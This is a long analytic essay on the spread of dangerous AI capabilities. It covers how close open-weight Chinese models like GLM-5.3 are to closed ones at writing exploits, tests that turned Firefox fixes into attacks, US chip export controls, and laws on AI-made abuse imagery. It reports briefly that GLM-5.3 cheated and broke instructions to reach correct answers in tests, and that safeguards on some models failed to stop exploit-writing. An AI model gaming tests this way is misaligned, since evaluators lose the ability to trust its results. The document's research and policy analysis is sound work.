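| June 16 | Z.ai publishes the weights of GLM-5.2, a weaker model | Anyone with a server |
| August 14 | Z.ai announces GLM-5.3 | Selected security partners |
| Late August | Z.ai publishes the weights of GLM-5.3 | Anyone with a server |

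Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview from commercial release and offered it for defensive work through Project Glasswing (Chmura, 2026, *Claude Mythos and the Acceleration of Cybersecurity Risk*). The company expected other developers to catch up. It limited the release so that defenders could work before attackers had anything comparable, according to its own publication, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026).

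OpenAI caught up with Anthropic almost immediately. GPT-5.5 became the second model to complete one of UK AISI's simulated attacks from start to finish, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. Even if Anthropic had never released Mythos Preview, another company would have had a model with this level of skill by the end of April.

In June, the US government prohibited foreign nationals anywhere from using Anthropic's most advanced models, according to *Banning Open Source AI Would Be A Mistake* (Lambert and Xu, 2026). The action applied only to Anthropic. Eleven days later, *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (Axios, 2026) reported that OpenAI had just made its specialised security model, GPT-5.5-Cyber, more permissive, and that this model beat Anthropic's newer Mythos 5 on key benchmarks. Between the action and the Axios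 report, Z.ai had published the weights of GLM-5.2, which no US order could withdraw.

GLM-5.2 could not yet do the whole job. In the comparison with Kimi K3, it never gained full control of an ExploitBench target.

GLM-5.3 arrived only two months later and was much better. It has the same base model as GLM-5.2, and Z.ai attributed all the gains to further training of that base model, according to eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*. Japan's AI Safety Institute found that GLM-5.3's ability to develop exploits was more than double its predecessor's, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026).

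People who downloaded the June release therefore got more than tests of GLM-5.2 could measure. The model was mediocre at writing exploits, but it was close to the one Z.ai started from when it doubled that ability. Few of these people have Z.ai's staff or computing power, so most could not have doubled it themselves.

Z.ai called the new skills "emergent" in the title of its announcement, but Axios reports that the company had specifically trained the model to find flaws by letting it practise in controlled environments. A developer can choose not to train a model this way, or can reduce the skill before release, as Moonshot AI said it did with Kimi K3.1 Pro.

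The news item *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Z.ai's partners tested GLM-5.3 for two weeks before the company released the weights under the MIT licence, which lets anyone use and alter them. Two weeks is long enough to fix a browser flaw and ship the fix, but far too short for the slower defensive work that Toner had in mind. Z.ai acknowledged that it would have no control over how people used or modified the model after release.

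### How far behind were open models?

In July, UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimated that open models were four to seven months behind, down from six to ten months for those released between January and September 2025. The range reflects two kinds of test. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released four months earlier. In the simulated company network that evaluators later used for Kimi K3, GLM-5.2 got about as far as Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. AISI treats the network result as weaker evidence because it has fewer networks than short tasks, and because a model that has the hacking skill for the next step may still stall if it can't manage a long job.

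*Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), by CAISI, the US government's testing centre, also placed the model level with Opus 4.6 in cybersecurity, a lag of about four months, and level in overall ability with GPT-5.2, which is about six months older than GLM-5.2.

The four-month lag left a large gap in capability because the best closed models had improved so much in that time. On ExploitBench, CAISI measured 21.4% for GLM-5.2 and 57.2% for Mythos Preview. AISI warned that its July figures did not predict whether open models would repeat the jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had made in April.

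By September, GLM-5.3 could apparently build exploits nearly as well as Mythos Preview, based on Anthropic's tests reported in *Anthropic Finds GLM-5.3 Nears Mythos Preview in Exploit Tests* (Abdullahi, 2026). If the two were equal, the lag would be about 143 days, from April 7 to late August, or just under five months. But in October, Barry placed GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind on Epoch AI's cybersecurity index.

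| Evaluator | Open model | Closest closed model or date | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK AISI, short tasks | GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| UK AISI, simulated network | GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.5 | almost 7 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.6 | about 4 months |
| Anthropic | GLM-5.3 | slightly below Mythos Preview | about 5 months if equal |
| Epoch AI | GLM-5.3 | the closed frontier of early 2026 | 6–7 months |

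The last two rows may be more consistent than they look. Closed models improved sharply between Opus 4.6 in February and Mythos Preview in April. If an open model falls just short of Mythos Preview, its lag is therefore counted from February, about six and a half months before the weights of GLM-5.3 came out. A small difference in skill can add nearly two months to the lag.

The measured gap also depends on which tests are used and how the models are run. Z.ai trained GLM-5.3 on cybersecurity tasks, so it may do better on exploits than on a broader mix of tasks. *How far behind are open models?* found that public benchmarks underestimated the general gap by almost half compared with private ones. It also warned that outside companies hosting open models sometimes run them badly, which can make the gap look larger than it is. CAISI avoided that problem by running GLM-5.2 on its own servers.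 UK AISI used outside hosts and made no special effort to get the most from the open models, so it thinks it slightly underestimated them.

Anthropic was assessing a competitor, and it has long argued for restricting powerful models. A finding that a rival's model is dangerous and poorly guarded supports that argument and makes Anthropic's own products look safer. But a company gains little commercially by announcing that a free model nearly matches one it had treated as exceptional. Other evaluators support the broad conclusion. Fasano and colleagues note that on September 17 CAISI had already called GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model in cybersecurity. The comparison with Mythos Preview rests mainly on Anthropic's own tests.

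The security company Irregular found a larger weakness in long attacks, where GLM-5.3 completed only 3 of 13 multi-stage scenarios at least once, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). This was Irregular's best result for an open model, but it was still behind the leading closed models. In separate tests, the model broke instructions and cheated to reach correct answers, as Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers*. Evaluators therefore have to check how the model got its answers as well as how high it scored.

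These lags reflect only differences in skill, but access also matters to an attacker. CAISI tested the closed models without the outer filters that ordinary customers face, and evaluators found that the safeguards on Z.ai's models often failed to prevent exploit-writing. A criminal may therefore get more help from GLM-5.3 than from a closed model half a year ahead.

### What defenders did with the time

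Glasswing's members found more than 10,000 flaws in critical software, according to Fasano and colleagues. Software makers then had to fix the flaws, and users had to install the fixes. Mozilla fixed 271 Firefox flaws that Mythos Preview had found, as The Next Web's *Mozilla patched 271 Firefox bugs found by Anthropic's Mythos* reports.

Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered* argues that using AI to find software flaws favours defenders in the long run. An attacker could once spend months looking for a single flaw that the software's makers had missed. If a model can cheaply find every flaw a human expert could, defenders can fix them first. Mozilla also says that an elite human researcher could have found every flaw it has seen from the model. This suggests that the number of flaws is limited, at least in code that nobody is changing.

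Z.ai said it had found 2,436 flaws across 269 projects, some of them about 40 years old, according to SC Media's *Chinese AI model GLM-5.3 shows advanced bug-finding capabilities* (2026). Z.ai has a product to promote, and Glasswing's members may have already reported some of the flaws. Even so, many projects evidently still had serious flaws in August, four months into the head start.

Publishing a fix also creates a temporary danger, because attackers can use it to find the flaw and exploit systems that haven't been updated. Security teams often have to test an update before they install it, and some systems have to go offline for the installation. Axios' *Anthropic's Mythos can exploit new flaws in hours* (2026) notes that most cyberattacks already target known flaws that organisations haven't fixed.

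In the spring, Anthropic tested whether Mythos Preview could turn software fixes into working exploits. Anthropic reported that the model built 8 exploits when given 18 recent Firefox fixes, and another 8 when given 21 fixes for the core of Windows, whose source code is secret. Each of the Windows exploits took full control of the system, and the slowest took about 5.7 hours to build. At the time, few people outside Anthropic and its partners had a model that could do this.

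### The Firefox test

Epoch AI then tried something similar with GLM-5.3, a model with public weights, and reported the results in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026). The researchers gave the model security fixes that Mozilla had published in its source code but not yet shipped to users. The model had to build a web page that would read a file from a visitor's computer and send it to an attacker, without the visitor clicking on anything. It succeeded against all six versions tested, each within 48 hours and for about $1,000 in computation. Its fastest attempt took 12 hours.

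The six versions, Firefox 156.0 to 158.0.1, included every release that was current between September 17 and October 26, according to KIberblick's *Offenes Modell macht Patches zu Exploits* (2026). The model received only information that was public on the day of each release, and it worked without further help after an initial instruction.

The $1,000 figure excludes a lot of preparation. Ament and colleagues spent more than $100,000 on the Firefox work, or roughly $17,000 for each of the six releases, including preliminary tests and the construction of a realistic offline environment. A novice with $1,000 could not have repeated the experiment from scratch, but a criminal group that had built such a set-up could keep using it. Firefox now ships an update every week, so attacking every update at $1,000 each would cost about $52,000 a year. An attacker who needed the full 48 hours would still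 have five days before the next update.

The result is weak evidence of whether GLM-5.3 is better than Mythos Preview, because Anthropic asked its model to build exploits from particular fixes, whereas Epoch AI let GLM-5.3 choose among all the fixes available. The attacks on the most recent versions also relied on another, unpublished flaw. Epoch AI reported it to Mozilla, which fixed it in Firefox 159.0 on October 27, and this should make later attacks harder.

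GLM-5.3 failed against Google's Chrome, even though Epoch AI spent around $100,000 on the attempt. Ament and colleagues note that better instructions or a stronger model might have succeeded. Still, the different results for two browsers of the same kind show that defenders' choices affect what a published model can do.

Mozilla had as good a chance to prepare as anyone. It had worked with Anthropic since early in the year and fixed hundreds of flaws, but six successive releases were still vulnerable. The head start reduced the number of old flaws, but each new fix gave attackers a clue to the flaw it corrected. Ament and colleagues recommend that software makers keep each fix private until it is ready to ship, and then ship it faster. Software makers can still do both long after a model's weights become public.

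### The PHP flaws and real attacks

On October 21 the maintainers of PHP, a programming language that an estimated 70% of websites use, released emergency fixes for two critical flaws. Security researchers had found them during audits with OpenAI and Google models, according to The Next Web's *PHP rushes out emergency patches*. Defenders had found the flaws first, as Toner's argument requires, but news of them spread before the fixes were ready, and many people feared that attackers with AI would act faster than website owners. TechTarget's *PHP2Shell postmortem*, published in December, reports that the BBC, the Wikimedia Foundation and others temporarily limited access to their sites.

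By October 26 attackers had broken into decoy servers that a researcher had left vulnerable, but SC Media UK had found no reports of mass attacks. Defenders therefore had time for emergency measures even after losing control of the announcement, though five days is too short to establish that most sites escaped.

Other attacks came within a day of a flaw's public disclosure. According to Digital Today, Google's *M-Trends 2026* report describes attackers exploiting a flaw in Langflow, a tool for building AI agents, after 20 hours, and one in a program called Marimo after less than 10. Many organisations can't install updates that fast, but the speed of these attacks doesn't show that the attackers used AI.

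There is less direct evidence of AI being used in attacks. In August the security company Dream reported that someone had used open-source AI agents in an automated attack on Taiwan's government, according to Axios. Hackers on Russian-language forums were already discussing how to use GLM-5.2 in June. But Jason Baker, a consultant at GuidePoint Security, told Axios that many of the AI-written exploits researchers had seen in real use were poor (*China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat*, 2026). He thought that most attackers lacked the skill to use AI at scale. His comments predate GLM-5.3, and such skill can spread quickly once somebody builds it into a tool.

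The largest theft of the autumn came in late October, when hackers took about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, according to The Record. They hijacked one of Binance's own AI tools, but the security executive Ori Segal told The Jerusalem Post that the other steps needed no AI. We can therefore learn little about AI exploit-writing from this theft.

Saxe argues in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency* that most of the criminal economy doesn't depend on any single task, and that a privately run model could help criminals with many tasks at once, such as moving through a victim's network and keeping a foothold there. If so, a lack of exploits may not be what holds most criminals back, and counting new exploits will miss much of the harm.

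### Lambert's reconsideration

Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects AI and defends open models, argued in early autumn that warnings about Mythos Preview were exaggerated. GLM-5.3 had reached a similar level, its weights had been public for over a month, and there was little public evidence that much had changed. He concluded that if Anthropic had accidentally released Mythos Preview's weights in April, "the world would have been more or less fine".

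The PHP flaws and a wave of other critical disclosures followed. Some people called this "Black October". In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) largely stands by the argument but admits to being nervous about it and no longer thinks "fine" is quite the right word. Lambert now expects a costly and turbulent period in which the whole industry changes how it works with software. Lambert also cites the Firefox exploit as an example of how many things have to go right for an attacker, who still has to set up a malicious page and get people to visit it.

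Lambert is right that the predicted catastrophe had not happened by the end of October. But the release of GLM-5.3 doesn't show what would have happened if Mythos Preview had leaked in April, on the day Anthropic announced it. Defenders had nearly five months to work before GLM-5.3's weights came out, and with such a leak they would have had none. Attackers might have been able to exploit the 271 flaws that Mozilla fixed, for instance.

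The calm doesn't prove that the head start prevented a disaster either. Attackers may simply have been slow to adopt the new model, or short of other skills, as Baker and Saxe suggest. One test would be to run GLM-5.3 on the software as it stood in early April and count how many of the flaws it finds have since been fixed by Glasswing's members. If most have been, the delay did a great deal of good. Nobody appears to have published such a comparison.

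### The case for public weights

Defenders need these models too, but closed ones sometimes refuse to help. When the hosting site Hugging Face investigated a breach involving OpenAI's models, the safeguards on leading American models blocked its requests, so it used GLM-5.2 instead, according to Axios. A filter can't easily tell an investigator studying an attack from someone planning one, because both ask about the same code.

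Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that systems able to stop one attack can help stop millions more. In The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*, a critic named Papadatos calls this overstated because attackers adapt faster than defenders. A ransomware gang, unlike a hospital, can change its methods in a week.

Cost and access also favour open models. The June action cut off everyone abroad, including defenders, from Anthropic's best models. AISI estimated that GLM-5.2 cost $6.12 per task and Opus 4.6 $15.17 on tasks that both solved reliably. People can also run an open model without sending confidential evidence to another company, which matters during a breach.

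A vetted service could meet some of these needs without public weights. OpenAI and Anthropic both let organisations register for models with fewer restrictions. But an organisation has to register before an emergency, and small ones are the least likely to have done so. *Restrictive AI cyber policy around both closed and open models* (Saxe, 2026) therefore argues that developers should offer their best security models widely, with monitoring and a quick response to abuse. Saxe thinks defenders can gain more than attackers because they are more numerous, have more chips and control the software under attack. These advantages belong mostly to large companies. A small clinic controls little of the software it runs and has to wait for its suppliers to fix it.

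Saxe also wants American developers to publish more open-weight models, for fear of leaving that market to others. This doesn't follow from the case for wider access to closed models, because a monitored service can reach nearly all the same defenders without the developer giving up control.

According to The Next Web, the White House's voluntary framework reviews certain closed models for cyber risk but leaves out open ones. It therefore misses the copies that developers control least. A commentary in Lawfare argues that governments should prepare for everyone to have a model as good as Mythos 5, because keeping such models from bad actors is "an unwinnable battle". It recommends that governments put more effort into securing their own systems and those of private companies.

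In late 2026, GLM-5.3 still needed a server and could not run on a home computer. But if small models catch up with the best models at hacking within a year, as Epoch AI found they had in general ability, one that hacks as well as Mythos Preview will run on a home computer by about April 2027.

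## Chip export controls after models have spread

A government that can't recall the weights of a model like GLM-5.3 can still try to control who gets the chips to run it. The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, and in November 2026 it extended the restrictions to Chinese companies that rent the chips in other countries. These controls do little to stop people using models that are already public, but they may do more to delay the next models, because training a model takes far more chips than running it.

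### Why chips are easier to control than files

Unlike someone who shares a model's weights, a smuggler who sells a chip no longer has it. Each task also uses up chip time, so anyone who wants twice as many exploits in the same time needs about twice as many chips.

Few companies can supply advanced AI chips. Nvidia designs most of the leading ones, and the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures them. New chips overtake old ones within a few years, so a developer that wants to keep up must return to the same suppliers. American law covers chips made in Taiwan because it applies to foreign products that depend on American technology.

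### American rules from 2022 to early 2026

The first controls, issued on October 7, 2022, covered advanced chips, supercomputers and chipmaking equipment. Nvidia then designed weaker chips for China that stayed within the limits. A year later, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) tightened the rules and blocked those chips as well.

In its last days in January 2025, the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion rule, formally the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025). It would have set up a worldwide licensing system for advanced chips, with different terms for different groups of countries. It also added a control on model weights, which according to the law firm Faegre Drinker (2025) applied to closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, about 14 times as many as were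 used to train GLM-5.

Published weights were exempt from the licence requirement. An export licence gives officials a chance to stop a delivery, but a developer that publishes its weights has already made them available to everyone. Oddly, the exemption meant that a developer would have needed a licence to send its weights to a data centre in some countries, but not to post the same file online for anyone to download.

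The government never enforced the rule, and the Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would withdraw it. The November 2026 rule formally removed most of it, including the export category for weights, as the law firm Morrison Foerster explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

Controls on the chips themselves loosened for a time. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), issued in January, ended the presumption that officials would refuse licences to sell certain chips to China and had them judge each application separately. It limits shipments of each product to half the volume that its maker sells for use in the United States, and requires buyers to screen out unauthorised remote users.

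Throughout this period, Chinese companies could rent chips that they could not import. The law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* that the Bureau of Industry and Security had decided in 2009, and confirmed in 2014, that selling computing power over a network was not an export. A data centre in Malaysia could therefore buy Nvidia chips and let a company in Beijing use them. In June, Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Trump officials fear a loophole let Chinese firms buy Nvidia Blackwells* that American officials also feared Chinese firms were buying Nvidia's banned Blackwell chips through foreign subsidiaries.

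### The rule of November 19, 2026

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) ended most of this freedom to rent. Suppliers now need a licence for advanced chips if they know the chips will go to a data centre that provides a significant amount of computing power to companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo. Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, counts more than 20 embargoed countries, including China, Iran and North Korea. The rule applies wherever the data centre is, and officials judge each application separately.

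An amount is significant if it exceeds 12 million units of "total processing performance". A chip's total processing performance is the number of operations it can do each second, in trillions, multiplied by the number of bits in the numbers it works on. Nvidia's H100, a common chip of the mid-2020s, does about 990 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so it scores about 15,800 (990 × 16). The threshold equals about 760 H100s, or roughly 200 of Nvidia's newer B300s.

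Several provisions make the rule harder to avoid. Morrison Foerster explains that the rule counts data centres together if their operators have linked them to work as one. A data centre that bought its chips to serve European customers needs a licence before using them to serve Chinese customers instead, even if it had no part in the original export. The rule also covers chips built into foreign-made servers.

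Data centres that already served Chinese customers have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to get a licence or face restrictions on future purchases. The rule exempts systems that recommend products or posts, such as those of online shops and social media companies.

The rule also covers smuggling. Exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where the bureau thinks buyers are unusually likely to pass them on. Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt if the exporter reports the shipments. Stan (2026) says in *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* that the exporter must do this monthly. The government also threatens import restrictions and other penalties against countries that tolerate evasion.

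The bureau says it wants to restrict both the training and the running of advanced models, but the threshold restricts training much more. Suppose a Chinese developer rents 760 H100s and gets 40% of their maximum speed. Training a model like GLM-5 would take about nine months:

7 × 10²⁴ ÷ (760 × 9.9 × 10¹⁴ × 0.4) ≈ 2.3 × 10⁷ seconds

The same chips could run about 95 compressed copies of GLM-5.2 at once, with eight chips for each copy. Being limited to that many chips would cripple a developer but hardly affect a hacking group.

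### First use, volume and successors

Once a model's weights are public, chip controls might keep people from using it at all, limit how much they can do with it, or delay the training of better models. Each case involves a very different number of chips.

| Activity | Chips needed |
|---|---|
| Running one copy of GLM-5.2 | 4 to 8 |
| Writing 100,000 exploits in a year at $1,000 each | about 1,600 B300s |
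| Training a model like GLM-5 in three months | about 2,300 H100s |
| Pre-training a leading model | tens or hundreds of thousands |

Chip controls can't prevent first use. Epoch AI's Firefox exploits each took about $1,000 of computation. In late November a B300 chip cost $7.19 an hour to rent, according to The Business Times, so $1,000 bought about 139 chip-hours, or 17 hours on a server with eight chips. That is a small fraction of the threshold, and ordinary companies rent such servers every day. The rule also applies only to companies from particular countries, so it doesn't cover a criminal in Paris or São Paulo who rents a server there.

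Producing exploits in large numbers is easier to limit. At the same price, 100,000 exploits would require $100 million of computation, or about 13.9 million chip-hours. Finishing them within a month would take about 19,000 B300s. Few organisations could rent that many chips without attracting attention, and a Chinese company renting them would be far above the threshold. But few attackers need anything like 100,000 exploits, since even one for every weekly Firefox update would be 52 a year.

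The limit on volume also weakens over time. If the cost of running a model of a given quality falls by a factor of nine each year, as Gundlach and colleagues assume, the $100 million bill drops to about $11 million after one year and $1.2 million after two. Controls on running a model are therefore most useful soon after its release, and mainly against large organisations. For example, they could stop a company from selling a dangerous service to millions of people, but they could not stop a gang from using the same model against a few hundred targets.

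Training successor models takes the most chips, and controls that delay it can affect people far outside China. Chinese developers publish the best open-weight models, so if they train the next one later, criminals everywhere also get it later. Kembery cites an estimate that training efficiency doubles every 8.4 months. At that rate, losing half its computing power would delay a developer's training of a given model by about 8.4 months, and losing three-quarters would delay it by about 17 months. The delay grows further only if the developer falls further behind in chips.

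Controls on large training runs can miss improvements to models that already exist, such as the further training that turned GLM-5.2 into GLM-5.3.

### Evidence that the controls slow developers down

Moonshot AI usually leaves about six months between major releases. People familiar with the matter told The Business Times that the company expects that gap to grow to 12 months or more if it loses all its overseas computing power.

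Longer intervals between releases would give defenders more time. A developer's latest model is three months old on average if it releases one every six months, and six months old if it releases one every 12 months. Moonshot's latest model would therefore lag the best closed ones by an extra three months on average, even if each new model came as close to them at release as before. That would nearly double the lag of about four months that Epoch AI measured in early 2026. Another open-weight developer could release a comparable model in the meantime, but other Chinese developers face the same rule, which may also delay Z.ai's GLM-5.5.

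This is a forecast from unnamed sources, and it describes the most severe case. Moonshot may get licences or rent amounts below the threshold. The company also has an interest in how people see the rule, though it's unclear whether it would gain more by exaggerating the damage or playing it down. As of early December, nobody could have observed the rule's effect on a finished model, because existing customers had until February to comply.

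The rule affected the chip market sooner. *US moves to 'close off indirect access' as Nvidia B300s hit resale* (Stan, 2026) reports that within a week sellers were offering thousands of B300s originally meant for data centres with Chinese customers. Nvidia had reportedly stopped server shipments to four Southeast Asian countries. AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026), a summary of work by the research firm SemiAnalysis, estimates that companies have delayed or cancelled $12.58 billion of AI cloud business since the rule.

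Data centres in Asia began offering spare capacity on these chips to American customers, and the rental price of a B300 fell by 7% between the end of October and late November. If the rule caused that fall, it made computing power slightly cheaper for everyone it does not cover, including anyone who wants to misuse a public model.

Epoch AI's *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (November 2026) provides longer-term evidence. Huawei's site at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, is one of the largest AI data centres in China, but Epoch AI estimated that it has about 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. A training run that took one month on all of Colossus 2 would take about 14 months at Horinger.

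Epoch AI attributes the difference to chips, since China has plenty of energy. Huawei makes far fewer chips than Nvidia, and its best ones do less work for the same electricity. The 2022 controls probably contributed to Huawei's lag, because they also cut China off from advanced chipmaking equipment, but Huawei might have trailed Nvidia without them. The comparison covers only single sites, so it omits chips that Chinese companies have smuggled, rented or spread across smaller data centres.

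### Smuggled chips, Huawei chips and better methods

Chips may have been smuggled on a very large scale. *No Red Flags*, a SemiAnalysis article (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026), estimates that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts of power have ended up in China. If each chip draws 1.5 to 2 kilowatts, including its share of cooling and networking, 1.5 gigawatts would power between 750,000 and a million chips.

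Part of Nanos and colleagues' evidence comes from trade statistics. The value of servers that China reports importing from Taiwan is 75 times the value that Taiwan reports sending to China. Such figures never match exactly, because China records where goods were made and Taiwan records where it first ships them. A server that travels through Malaysia therefore counts as Taiwanese in Chinese data and as a sale to Malaysia in Taiwanese data. But the servers that came through Malaysia and Indonesia cost $350,000 to $450,000 on average, and Nanos and colleagues say only AI servers cost that much. They estimate this trade at about $11 billion or more in 2026.

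The prices are good evidence that many AI servers reached China by this route. They are weaker evidence for the total of 1.5 gigawatts, which also depends on private data that SemiAnalysis sells to subscribers. Other reports also suggest that chips are reaching China. US officials suspect that Megaspeed, a Singapore company that reportedly agreed to $12 billion in deals with Nvidia, has passed chips to China. In late November, after the new rule took effect, a vendor in Shenzhen was still selling Nvidia chips and said that Russians and Iranians bought them too.

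Still, smuggling can't have met all of China's demand, because Moonshot expects a delay from losing its overseas data centres. Smuggled chips cost more, come without the maker's support and may arrive in batches too small for a large training run. The controls can therefore slow developers down even though many chips get through.

Chinese developers can also use American chips legally under the new rule. According to Nanos and colleagues, a Chinese company may build a data centre in the United States and use it from abroad, because chips that never leave the country are not exports.

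Huawei's chips can substitute for Nvidia's, at least for running models. In December DeepSeek announced that Huawei's Ascend 950 chips already handled substantial live traffic for its V4.1 Flash model, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips*. DeepSeek also published the software it uses for this, so other companies can copy the set-up. Export controls on Nvidia chips will therefore have less and less effect on running Chinese models in China. Training is harder to move to Huawei's chips because thousands of chips have to work together for weeks. AIAIAI.FYI reports that SemiAnalysis nevertheless thinks Chinese developers may train their models at home and run them abroad, which would reserve their scarcest chips for training.

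Better methods can also make up for some of the chips that developers lose. If Z.ai is right that GLM-5.4 matches models three or four times its size, a restricted developer can manage with smaller models. But developers would use these methods anyway to save money, and those with more chips can use them to stay ahead.

### Customer checks, location tracking and distributed training

The November rule makes data centres responsible for identifying their customers and those customers' ultimate owners. A cloud provider can cut off a customer at any time, whereas a chip seller can't easily take back a chip. The main weakness of customer checks is that a company can rent through an intermediary, and a provider that sees only the intermediary's name may not know who is using its machines. The Business Times cites a New York Times report that a firm called Speedmatrix operated Nvidia chips at a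 data centre in Johor, Malaysia, on behalf of Alibaba.

Customer checks are even less useful against small-scale misuse. A person who rents eight chips to run GLM-5.3 may give their real name, pay with a valid credit card and have no connection to an embargoed country. To learn what that person is doing, the provider would have to inspect what they run on the chips, and honest customers with confidential data would resent such inspections.

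Governments could also require chips whose location can be checked remotely. A trusted server sends the chip a challenge, the chip signs it with a secret key, and the server measures how long the reply takes. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond. If the reply arrives within 10 milliseconds of the challenge being sent, the chip can be at most 1,000 kilometres away. Shenzhen is about 2,600 kilometres from Singapore, so a chip there could not answer a server in Singapore in less than 26 milliseconds.

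A location check could detect a chip smuggled from Malaysia to China. It could not detect a Chinese company renting the chip over a network, because the chip would still be where its buyer had said. It also would not work on chips already sold without the feature. A smuggler could stop a chip from responding, which would reveal that it was missing but not where it had gone.

Developers can get around both kinds of control with distributed training, which splits a training run among many sites, each small enough to escape notice or stay below a threshold. Its main weakness is slow communication between sites. In ordinary training, the chips combine their results after every step, usually within seconds. For a model of GLM-5's size, one full set of updates at 16 bits per parameter is about 1,500 GB, which takes about 20 minutes to send over a connection of 10 gigabits per second.

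Researchers have found ways for sites training a model together to exchange updates less often and to compress them, though this makes training less efficient. If these methods improve, regulators will find it harder to decide which sites to count as linked. The November rule counts data centres as linked when they share resources and work as a unified whole, and it isn't clear whether that includes sites that exchange updates only every few hours. But a developer that spreads its training across 20 sites still needs at least as many chips in total as it would at one. Distributed training is therefore more useful for hiding chips that a developer already has than for making up for a shortage.

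## Image generators and sexual abuse imagery

People have been able to run image generators on home computers since August 2022, when Stability AI published the weights of Stable Diffusion, a model that turns written descriptions into pictures. Chip controls can do little about a model that runs on a home computer. Some people altered Stable Diffusion and later models to make child sexual abuse material, and others to make fake nude pictures of real people. Nobody needs a server, a laboratory or a supplier's consent to do this, so the capability is fully diffused. Governments and companies can still act against the images, the tools built to make them, and the businesses that help people find them.

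### Removals that came too late

Stability AI gave the weights to researchers earlier that August, and someone posted them on 4chan before the public release on August 22. The file was about 4 GB and ran on a gaming graphics card. The software came with a filter for sexual images, but Stability AI could not enforce it on users' own machines. Within days, nobody could have listed everyone who had a copy, let alone verified that they had deleted it. Rebuilding the model soon became cheap. In April 2023 the company MosaicML reported that it could train a comparable model from scratch for less than $50,000.

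| Date | Step | What stayed in circulation |
|---|---|---|
| November 2022 | Stability AI publishes version 2, trained on data with most sexual images filtered out | Every earlier version |
| December 2023 | The German non-profit LAION withdraws LAION-5B, an index of training images | Models already trained on it |
| August 2024 | Runway, which helped develop Stable Diffusion, removes version 1.5 from Hugging Face | Private copies and reposts |
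| May 2025 | Civitai, a site for sharing image models, bans those that imitate real people | Copies that users posted elsewhere |

LAION-5B was a list of links to more than five billion captioned images. A researcher at the Stanford Internet Observatory found over 3,000 entries that he suspected were child abuse images, and outside organisations confirmed about 1,000 of them. LAION published a cleaned list in August 2024, but it could help only with future models. Runway published Stable Diffusion 1.5 and removed it 22 months later. The removal may have made the model slightly harder for newcomers to find, but it came far too late to recall the copies people had already downloaded.

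### Making, possessing and sharing images

Police can prosecute someone for an image without knowing who holds the model that made it. YJLC's *AI generated child sexual abuse material* explains that in England and Wales it doesn't matter how the image was made. A 1978 law covers realistic images of child abuse, including fakes, and a 2009 law covers cartoons and other drawings.

The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity that finds child sexual abuse material online and gets it removed, says in *AI-generated Child Sexual Abuse Imagery* that AI-made material is legal in some EU member states. A proposed EU directive would criminalise making and distributing it. In February 2025 Europol announced 25 arrests in an operation across 19 countries against people connected with a site that sold such material. It said the lack of national laws had made the investigation exceptionally difficult.

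Law on fake nude images of adults came later. In Britain, creating one without the person's consent, or asking someone else to, became an offence on February 6, 2026, under *The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 (Commencement No. 5) Regulations 2026*. Parliament had passed the offence the previous summer, but ministers had not set a start date. According to the law firm Wiggin's *Non-consensual Intimate Images* (2026), ministers acted after a scandal in which users got Grok, the chatbot built into the social network X, to produce sexualised versions of people's photographs.

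### Tools built for the purpose

Britain has also outlawed two kinds of tool, through an Act that became law on April 29, 2026. The offences cover different things and took effect at different times.

| | Child abuse image generators | "Nudification" tools |
|---|---|---|
| Making, adapting or supplying one | Offence | Offence |
| Possessing one | Offence | No offence |
| Maximum sentence | 5 years | 3 years |
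| Status in 2026 | Not in force in late August | In force from June 29 |

The *Crime and Policing Act 2026* makes it a crime to possess a program, file or service that someone has made or adapted to create child abuse images. This is an unusual power over a capability that has already spread. The government can't find every copy, but police who find an altered model while searching a suspect's computer for any reason could bring a charge for that alone. The offence does not cover ordinary image generators, so the original Stable Diffusion file remains legal.

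By October, news reports such as *AI-generated child sexual abuse images in first half of 2026 already exceed* (2026) described the ban on these models as existing law. Ministers may have brought the offence into force by then, or journalists may have overlooked the difference between passing an Act and bringing it into force.

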